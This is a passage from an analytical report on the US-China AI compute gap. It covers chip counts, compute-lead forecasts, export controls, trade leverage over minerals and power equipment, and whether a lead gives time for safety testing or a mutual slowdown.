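Most of the Chinese chips were slow. The table below converts CSIS's count into H100e, using the H20's speed for all chips of its generation and the 910C's speed for all Huawei chips.

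| Chips in China, end of 2025 | Number | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 0.3 to 1 | 240,000 to 790,000 |
| Nvidia H20 and B20 | 1,900,000 | About 0.15 | 290,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,900,000 | At most 0.76 | At most 1,440,000 |

China's 4.6 million accelerators have the computing power of at most 2.5 million H100s, or about half an H100 each. The American total was equivalent to about 13 million H100s, or 0.9 for each accelerator that CSIS counted. By this measure, the American lead is at least 5 to 1. Ho reports from customs data that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of its AI computing power, which means China's chips are slower than average.

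Even H100e may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 76 percent based on its specifications.

CSIS's projection has errors in both directions. It assumed that Nvidia would ship 1.9 million H20s and B20s in 2024 and 2025, but Washington halted H20 sales for several months in 2025. It also left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

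### Could China catch up by pooling its compute?

CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the best American models, so national totals aren't what matters most. When CSIS wrote, the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips. CSIS thought China could match those and perhaps keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. It expected concentrating chips this way to stop working when training a single model requires millions of them.

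AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China combines chips equal to 10 percent of the world's compute in one national project, more than OpenAI had.

About half of the compute China had at the end of 2025 would equal Colossus 2. But those chips would be hard to combine, because they come in many types that don't work well together and belong to different companies. Combining them would also leave fewer chips for other labs and for answering users' requests.

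So far there is little sign of pooling on this scale. Horinger has about 113,000 chips, slightly more than CSIS's threshold of 100,000, but they are equivalent to only 81,000 H100s. The original Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China could have a larger cluster that outsiders haven't found. CSIS suggests that China could disguise one as an aluminum smelter and that outsiders might learn of it one or two years late.

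### Why forecasts of the lead disagree

McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. He estimated that China's own factories could not make that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, or about 1.3 million and 2 million H100e. Epoch AI expects lower output, so his conclusion about Chinese production seems likely to hold.

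The weak assumption in McGuire's forecast is its figure of 3 million H200s. That is three times what IFP thinks the January 2026 rule could allow, and only about 100,000 seem to have reached the mainland. The forecast is best read as an estimate of what the controls and Beijing's own limits have together kept out of China.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It considers two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production:

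| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls on rentals and smuggling, and no H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls more than triple the American lead in 2030 in the scenario where Chinese chip production grows too slowly to meet the country's needs, but increase it by only about two-thirds in the scenario where production grows quickly.

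Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a slower change, with China's share of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, rising from about 11 percent to about 15 percent by 2031. This measure makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

The research firm Bernstein makes the most optimistic forecast for China, though its report is available only second-hand, through AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, a summary on a news aggregator. Bernstein puts American compute at about 35 zettaFLOPS (1 zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations a second) and Chinese compute at about 5. If these are 8-bit operations, the totals are about 17.7 million and 2.5 million H100e. Bernstein estimates that China could match the United States by 2035, or have more than three times as much compute if a power shortage limits American growth.

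### How a power-bound United States could keep growing

China's compute would have to grow about 24 percent a year faster than America's to go from a 7 to 1 disadvantage to parity in nine years, and about 40 percent a year faster to reach three times America's total in the same period.

Even with no additional electricity, American companies could double their compute about every two years by replacing old chips, if performance per watt keeps improving by 40 percent a year. Over nine years, their compute would grow about 20-fold. This table shows how fast China would have to grow under different assumptions about American power:

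| Annual growth in US power for AI | Annual growth in US compute | Chinese growth needed to match the US in 2035 | Chinese growth needed for three times US compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 74% | 96% |
| 10% | 54% | 91% | 116% |
| 30% | 82% | 126% | 155% |

China's compute is growing by about 75 percent in 2026, from roughly 2 million to 3.5 million H100e. If that rate continued for nine years, China would catch up only if American power for AI almost stopped growing. This result is sensitive to the assumed growth in compute per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, which means compute per watt rose by only about 26 percent a year. At that rate, if American power for AI did not grow at all, China could catch up in the same nine years by growing its compute 56 percent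 a year.

But American power is very unlikely to go nine years without growing, since turbine makers are already expanding and some data centers can use spare power outside peak hours.

Bernstein also assumes that Chinese chips will go from about 25 percent of the energy efficiency of American chips to more than 50 percent by 2035. At 50 percent, China would need twice as much electricity for AI as the United States to match American compute, or six times as much to have triple the American compute. China could probably generate that power, but it would also have to make and pay for the chips.

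Bernstein mentions nearly $1 trillion of potential Chinese spending on AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $1 trillion would pay for about 26 gigawatts. With chips half as efficient as American ones, this would provide as much computing power as about 13 gigawatts of American chips, less than the 15.1 gigawatts at the large AI sites Epoch AI already tracks. If the $1 trillion is a total, it seems far too little for China to catch up by 2035 unless prices fall sharply. If it is annual, the forecast is more plausible.

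### How far behind are Chinese models?

In April 2026, Chan wrote that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind American ones. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

The gap in months between American and Chinese models is probably more informative than the gap in benchmark scores, because scores on any one test bunch together once several models do well on it. Benchmark scores make the gap look smaller. The best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percentage points apart in Stanford's 2026 index, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*.

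McGuire reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a sevenfold lead in compute equals roughly 16 months of growth, and a fourteenfold lead roughly 22. A nine-month gap corresponds to only a threefold difference in training compute, so Chinese labs do better than the national totals would suggest.

More efficient algorithms may be one reason the gap has narrowed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that Chinese labs have caught up somewhat despite having less compute, partly through greater efficiency. Efficiency gains can be large. Stanford HAI finds that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American model with almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, gets similar results on several benchmarks, largely because its developers chose and cleaned their training data well. But American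 labs can use the same techniques, especially when Chinese labs publish them, so efficiency explains a smaller gap only to the extent that Chinese labs are better at it.

Chinese labs can also train on the answers of American models, a practice known as distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, though analysts told Osmonbekov that it was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Anthropic believes American policy on distillation and chips will determine how close Chinese labs stay through 2028. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has an interest in restricting them.

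Distillation would explain why Chinese labs can follow closely without overtaking. A crackdown on distillation could also help explain why the gap may now be widening. Ahmed lists it among the causes, along with export controls and immature Chinese chips. These changes happened together, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

Probably the most important explanation is that much of the American lead doesn't go into training the best model. For example, Anthropic's main training run for Mythos used only a small part of the company's power. The rest can go to experiments and running models for customers. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for this kind of work appears to be growing much faster than the supply of compute.

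A tenfold lead in compute may give the United States about ten times as much AI work, without making its best model ten times as good. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that the country with more compute can put more of them to work, including in AI research. Revenue is consistent with this view. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, close to the ratio of the two countries' compute. Lower Chinese prices probably account for some of the revenue gap.

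The American lead in running models could be growing faster than H100e suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the newest Nvidia systems account for much of that gain, most of it went to countries that can buy them.

The gap between American and Chinese models may also be small because new compute takes time to affect them. A company has to install the chips, run experiments, train a model and test it before release. Since most of the world's AI chips are less than a year old, models released in 2026 partly reflect the smaller American lead of 2024 and 2025. If this delay matters much, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. If they stay within nine months of American models while the compute gap keeps growing, efficiency and distillation are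 probably helping them more than the delay is.

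## Do the controls still shape how the two countries race?

The controls still slow Chinese AI developers and affect what they choose to build. They are less useful for bargaining, because Washington can't take back a chip once it has shipped, while China has been renewing its own concessions only two months at a time. China also supplies half of the lithium-ion batteries the United States imports, and those batteries matter more when electricity is scarce. The controls might give American developers extra months for safety testing, but nothing requires them to use the time that way.

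Washington can use export controls to slow China or as something to trade in negotiations. These two kinds of leverage conflict, because a control stops slowing China once Washington gives it up.

### How a shortage of chips changes what Chinese developers do

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan says the controls limit Chinese labs' compute and make it harder for them to train models on the American scale. The labs have responded by linking more of their weaker chips together and writing software that gets more out of each one.

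*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for this response in research papers and in code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted relative to American research toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models and fine-tuning only some of their parameters.

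They also counted how often developers copied language-model projects to modify them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones, a difference of about one copy a week for every eight projects. The difference was largest around new export controls that directly limited access to chips.

The controls may not have caused all of this association. Comparing the two countries rules out causes that affected both equally, but a popular Chinese model released in the same weeks could also have attracted more Chinese developers than American ones.

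A shortage of chips also gives a developer a reason to publish its models for anyone to download, because customers can then run them on their own hardware and the developer needs fewer chips to serve them. Jin and colleagues instead emphasize that Chinese companies depend less on foreign systems when they can run and adapt a model themselves. Z.ai and Moonshot have both moved toward more open releases.

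Open models can also win users abroad. David Edelman, a former White House official who appears with Chan, says some American companies privately admit to using Chinese open models because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. But China was promoting open-source software as early as 2015, and the US government also supported open-source AI before the controls. The chip shortage probably strengthened a policy China already had.

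### Would China have built its own chip industry anyway?

People who expect the controls to backfire usually argue that they push China to make its own chips. Chan accepts that the controls slow China now, but says they have also driven it to try to reproduce almost the whole semiconductor supply chain at home, from lithography machines to chemicals and design software. He doubts that any country has tried this before. Edelman asks whether Xi Jinping would have had enough domestic support for such an expensive program without the American restrictions, and thinks we may never know.

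Huawei's history supports the argument. After the United States restricted Huawei's use of Android in 2019, the company developed its own operating system. CSIS describes a later Huawei plan to remove American components from its entire chip supply chain, including design software.

On the other side, China made technological self-reliance a national priority in its five-year plans for 2016 to 2020 and 2021 to 2025, both written before the chip controls of October 2022. The second plan is weaker evidence because China wrote it after the US had restricted Huawei. The first shows that China already wanted self-reliance before then, but not how much it would have spent on it without US restrictions.

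Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even though Washington had allowed the sales, which shows that China's drive for self-reliance no longer depends on American bans. Lifting the controls now would therefore probably not persuade China to abandon its chip industry.

The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei and its Chinese rivals more customers, but the controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips they can make. In 2026 Chinese designers already have more orders than they can fill, so the extra demand mostly raises their prices. The higher revenue can pay for new factories, but those factories still need the machines that the controls restrict.

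The controls do not seem to have backfired so far, even on the extreme assumption that China would make no AI chips without them. All Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Spending the country's chip budget on Nvidia's B300s instead would have bought more than 4 million H100e, if Nvidia could have supplied them and Beijing had let them in. On these assumptions, the controls leave China with about 3 million fewer H100e this year.

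The result could be different in 2030, when Epoch AI's optimistic scenario has Huawei making the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s. But without the controls, Chinese companies could also have bought much faster foreign chips by then for the same money, and China would probably still have built part of its chip industry. The controls would have backfired only if the Chinese output they caused exceeded the imports they prevented.

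### Chips in the trade talks

China has used its own export controls in negotiations with Washington. It restricted some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened the restrictions in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It then suspended the wider controls as part of the trade truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea. In the weeks after that meeting, Trump decided to allow H200 sales.

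In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. The American rule on remote access followed on November 16. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced it (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

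The rule took effect on November 19, and five days later China extended another concession. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States will stay suspended until January 27. So China did not use one of its most obvious countermeasures, but it shortened the suspension from a year to two months. The main Chinese limits on exports to the United States now stand as follows:

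| Goods | China's limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | General ban | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Graphite | Stricter checks on buyers and uses | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | Controls announced in October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
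| Goods with military uses, for American military users | Ban | In force |
| Drone parts and technology | Stricter controls | Announced in August 2026 |

The rare earth row comes from Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), the military row from Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and the last row from Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

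A suspended limit can still cause trouble if companies expect it to return. A limit in force can also do damage without formally banning exports. In 2025, companies applying for Chinese mineral licenses faced growing delays and demands for sensitive data, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025).

### What Washington has to trade

Offering H200s gives Washington little leverage, since Beijing doesn't want many of them. Beijing seems to care more about stopping new restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needs to end the "spiral of additional export controls". Washington's strongest offers may therefore be promises not to tighten the rules, or better access to memory and chipmaking machines.

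Trading machines and advanced chips for minerals would put Washington at a disadvantage, because a Chinese company can use an imported chip for years, whatever happens to the truce, while Beijing can bring back a mineral ban within weeks. If Washington allowed Blackwell sales in return for a two-month suspension of the ban, it could face the same demand again two months later, with the first chips already in Chinese data centers.

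Rented computing time would be easier to trade, because a government can cut it off. Under the November rule, many data centers abroad must apply for a license to serve Chinese companies. In principle, Washington could grant short licenses and renew them only while minerals kept arriving. It has not said it plans to do this, and Chinese companies would be reluctant to build a business on access that could end quickly.

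Congress may also limit what the president can offer China. If it passes the AI OVERWATCH Act, for 18 months he would be unable to offer to lift the ban on the most advanced chips, which would make the ban a more reliable way to slow China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January, so Beijing has a reason to settle before then.

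### Chinese equipment in the American power supply

American data centers need transformers, batteries and other electrical equipment before they can use their chips. China's share of that equipment varies enormously:

| Equipment | China's share | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | 50% | Value of US imports, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Transformers | 3% | Value of US imports, July 2025 to June 2026 |
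| High-voltage circuit breakers | Under 1% | Value of US imports, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Inverters | About 40% | US volumes supplied by Chinese companies in 2025 |

The first three figures come from Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026), and the last comes from Utility Dive. Inverters convert the direct current from batteries and solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses.

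Batteries give China the most leverage. Data centers use them for backup power and would need far more to run on solar. Canary Media reports that China makes roughly three-fifths of the lithium-ion batteries in American grid installations. South Korea supplies 15 percent of American lithium-ion battery imports and Japan 13 percent, and Rystad Energy thinks no other country could replace the Chinese supply at the scale required.

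China has much less direct leverage over transformers. The United States imports about 80 percent of its large transformers, mostly from friendly countries, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). Mexico alone supplies 34 percent of American transformer imports by value, while China supplies 3 percent. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates the 2026 shortage at 15 percent of demand. If China's share is also 3 percent for large transformers, losing those imports would raise the shortage to about 17 percent.

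But the loss would fall mainly on data centers. Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie says utilities have largely avoided Chinese transformers for years, while data centers have bought them to shorten the wait. The shortage is worst for the largest sizes, which data centers have been ordering from China. He has also seen Chinese transformer imports quadruple, according to Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order*.

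Wood Mackenzie also writes that China has supplied almost all American imports of such power equipment since the start of 2025. That can't be true of imports from all countries combined if Rystad Energy's figures are right. Wood Mackenzie may be counting only imports from the 24 countries that a new American order could affect, most of which sell the United States very little.

China could also put pressure on suppliers in other countries. It made 94 percent of the world's permanent magnets in 2024. When it restricted rare earth magnets in 2025, shipments to the United States fell sharply and some American factories ran short. Its October 2025 rare earth controls would also have covered certain foreign products made with materials processed in China. The Climate Leadership Council warns that China could restrict transformer parts in the same way. China hasn't done so yet, and none of the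 limits listed above covers finished transformers.

### Why a power shortage strengthens China's position

When a site has its chips and is waiting for power, a late battery or transformer loses it all the computing it could have done during the delay. American companies would lose little compute from the same delay if they had plenty of electricity and too few chips. A gigawatt of IT power at the efficiency of the Stargate site in Abilene runs about 1.2 million H100e. Delaying that gigawatt by a year would leave more computing power idle than Huawei's total output for 2026.

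American companies would pay a great deal for the missing parts, but that helps only if another supplier can make them in time. New transformers already take an average of two and a half years to arrive.

Power shortages also weaken Washington's bargaining position. If American companies can't run the chips themselves, they have less reason to resist chip sales to China and more reason to ask for Chinese equipment. A president who wanted quick relief for American data centers could be tempted to trade chips for that equipment, even though China would gain far more computing power from the chips than the United States gave up.

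For now, Washington is doing more than Beijing to restrict this trade. On August 26, 2026, Trump signed an order against foreign power grid equipment, citing the country's growing dependence on electricity for data centers and AI. The Energy Department must write the detailed rules by December 24. They could cover batteries at data centers as well as grid equipment, and perhaps Chinese-owned factories in Korea or Mexico.

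Chinese commentators have called the order self-defeating. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst quoted by Chi (2026) in *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs*, points out that the Energy Department found no evidence of malicious equipment in the roughly 30 Chinese inverters it examined. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but the practical objection has merit. A broad ban would immediately cause much of the damage that a Chinese embargo might cause later. It would also make American buyers find other suppliers, and once they had, China would have no equipment left to withhold from them.

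China's leverage over power equipment should weaken over time. South Korean companies are winning American transformer orders partly because they have factories in the United States, and Rystad Energy expects American factories to be able to make 126 gigawatts of inverters a year by 2028. China's leverage is probably strongest in 2027, when American chip deliveries may grow faster than the power supply.

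### Does a lead give American developers time to be careful?

At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for using controls to gain time. He said developers couldn't easily slow down while rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both countries to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could work it out. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the policy.

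Strict controls might gain the United States roughly four to ten months, based on Rhodium Group's scenarios. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict controls raise the American lead in 2030 from 5:1 to 17:1, a factor of 3.4. The compute used to train leading models has been growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so this increase equals about ten months of growth. If Chinese production grows quickly, the lead rises only from 3:1 to 5:1, which equals about four months.

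Those months would be useful for testing a model, but they are a lead in compute, and the lead in models is smaller. If Chinese models are nine months behind and an American developer stops training for three months, its lead would fall to six months, assuming Chinese labs continue at the same speed. The lead would shrink by less if those labs rely on copying American models, because the pause would also leave them less to copy.

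An American developer would still have to worry about other American companies, which are probably closer behind it than Chinese ones. Chan describes a race among American labs to be the first to build AI that can do anything a person can do at a desk. Chip controls on China don't slow that race, so they give American developers time to be careful only if the developers agree to wait or the government makes all of them wait.

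Edelman also doubts that competition with China drives most American policy. He thinks people often add "race" afterwards as a justification. If he is right, a larger lead over China might weaken that justification without slowing American developers.

A narrower safety argument for a lead concerns hacking. Chan thinks it would be bad for the United States if China were the first to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because China could test it on American defenses. An American lead helps even if nobody slows down, since American companies can use such a model to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

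### Do the controls make agreement harder?

Critics reply that trying to hold China back makes it less willing to cooperate on safety. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that neither country could win an AI arms race and that both should cooperate. Chan, who supports keeping a lead in some areas, warns that separating the two countries' AI research too crudely could backfire on the United States.

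The events of 2026 only partly support this view. Beijing did respond to the November rule with threats. But in September, with strict chip controls in force, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed with Chinese leaders a line for reporting serious AI incidents (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On the day the rule took effect, both presidents promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account of their meeting.

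So the controls haven't prevented the two governments from talking about safety. But a communication channel is much easier to agree on than a slowdown would be, because neither side has to give up any computing power for it.

### What each country would give up in a mutual slowdown

A limit that sounds equal would affect the two countries very differently:

| What both countries would limit | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
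|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | Its developers reach the limit first | Little until its developers catch up |
| New AI chips | At least 17 million H100e a year | About 1.5 million H100e a year, and the growth of its chip industry |
| Electricity for AI | Growth stops almost at once | Little until it has many more chips |

For example, a cap of 10 gigawatts of IT power for each country would bind the United States immediately. The chips it should have by the end of 2026 need roughly 25 gigawatts, even at Abilene's efficiency. China's 3.5 million H100e would need about 7 gigawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, so China could keep growing.

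The two countries would also prefer different kinds of pause. If both had stopped training new models for all of 2026 but kept installing chips, American compute would still have grown from about 6.4 times China's to 8.5 times. China would therefore have reason to demand a limit on chips as well, but it might also reject a chip freeze because that would lock in its disadvantage.

Different shortages can sometimes make a deal easier, because each side has something the other wants. China wants chips and the machines to make them, and the United States wants minerals, batteries and transformers. Trading these might improve relations, but it would also ease both shortages, so AI would advance faster in both countries rather than slow down.

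Checking that both sides kept their promises would also be difficult. Outsiders can estimate the size of a large data center from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. But CSIS expects China to keep its chip production secret and perhaps publish misleading targets for its computing capacity. China's spare electricity would also make a hidden site easier to supply. In the United States, developers of a new gigawatt site usually have to apply for permits and a grid connection or gas supply, which creates records.

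Chinese self-reliance would make this even harder. The seller and the US government have a record of how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies buy legally, but nobody outside China has a comparable record of Huawei's chips.

The difference between the two shortages therefore probably makes a broad slowdown harder to agree on, especially one that limits chips or electricity. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to agree on, because China would give up little at first and both countries could still use their computers for other work. American developers would give up the most, so Washington would have to believe the danger was serious enough to justify leaving part of its lead unused.
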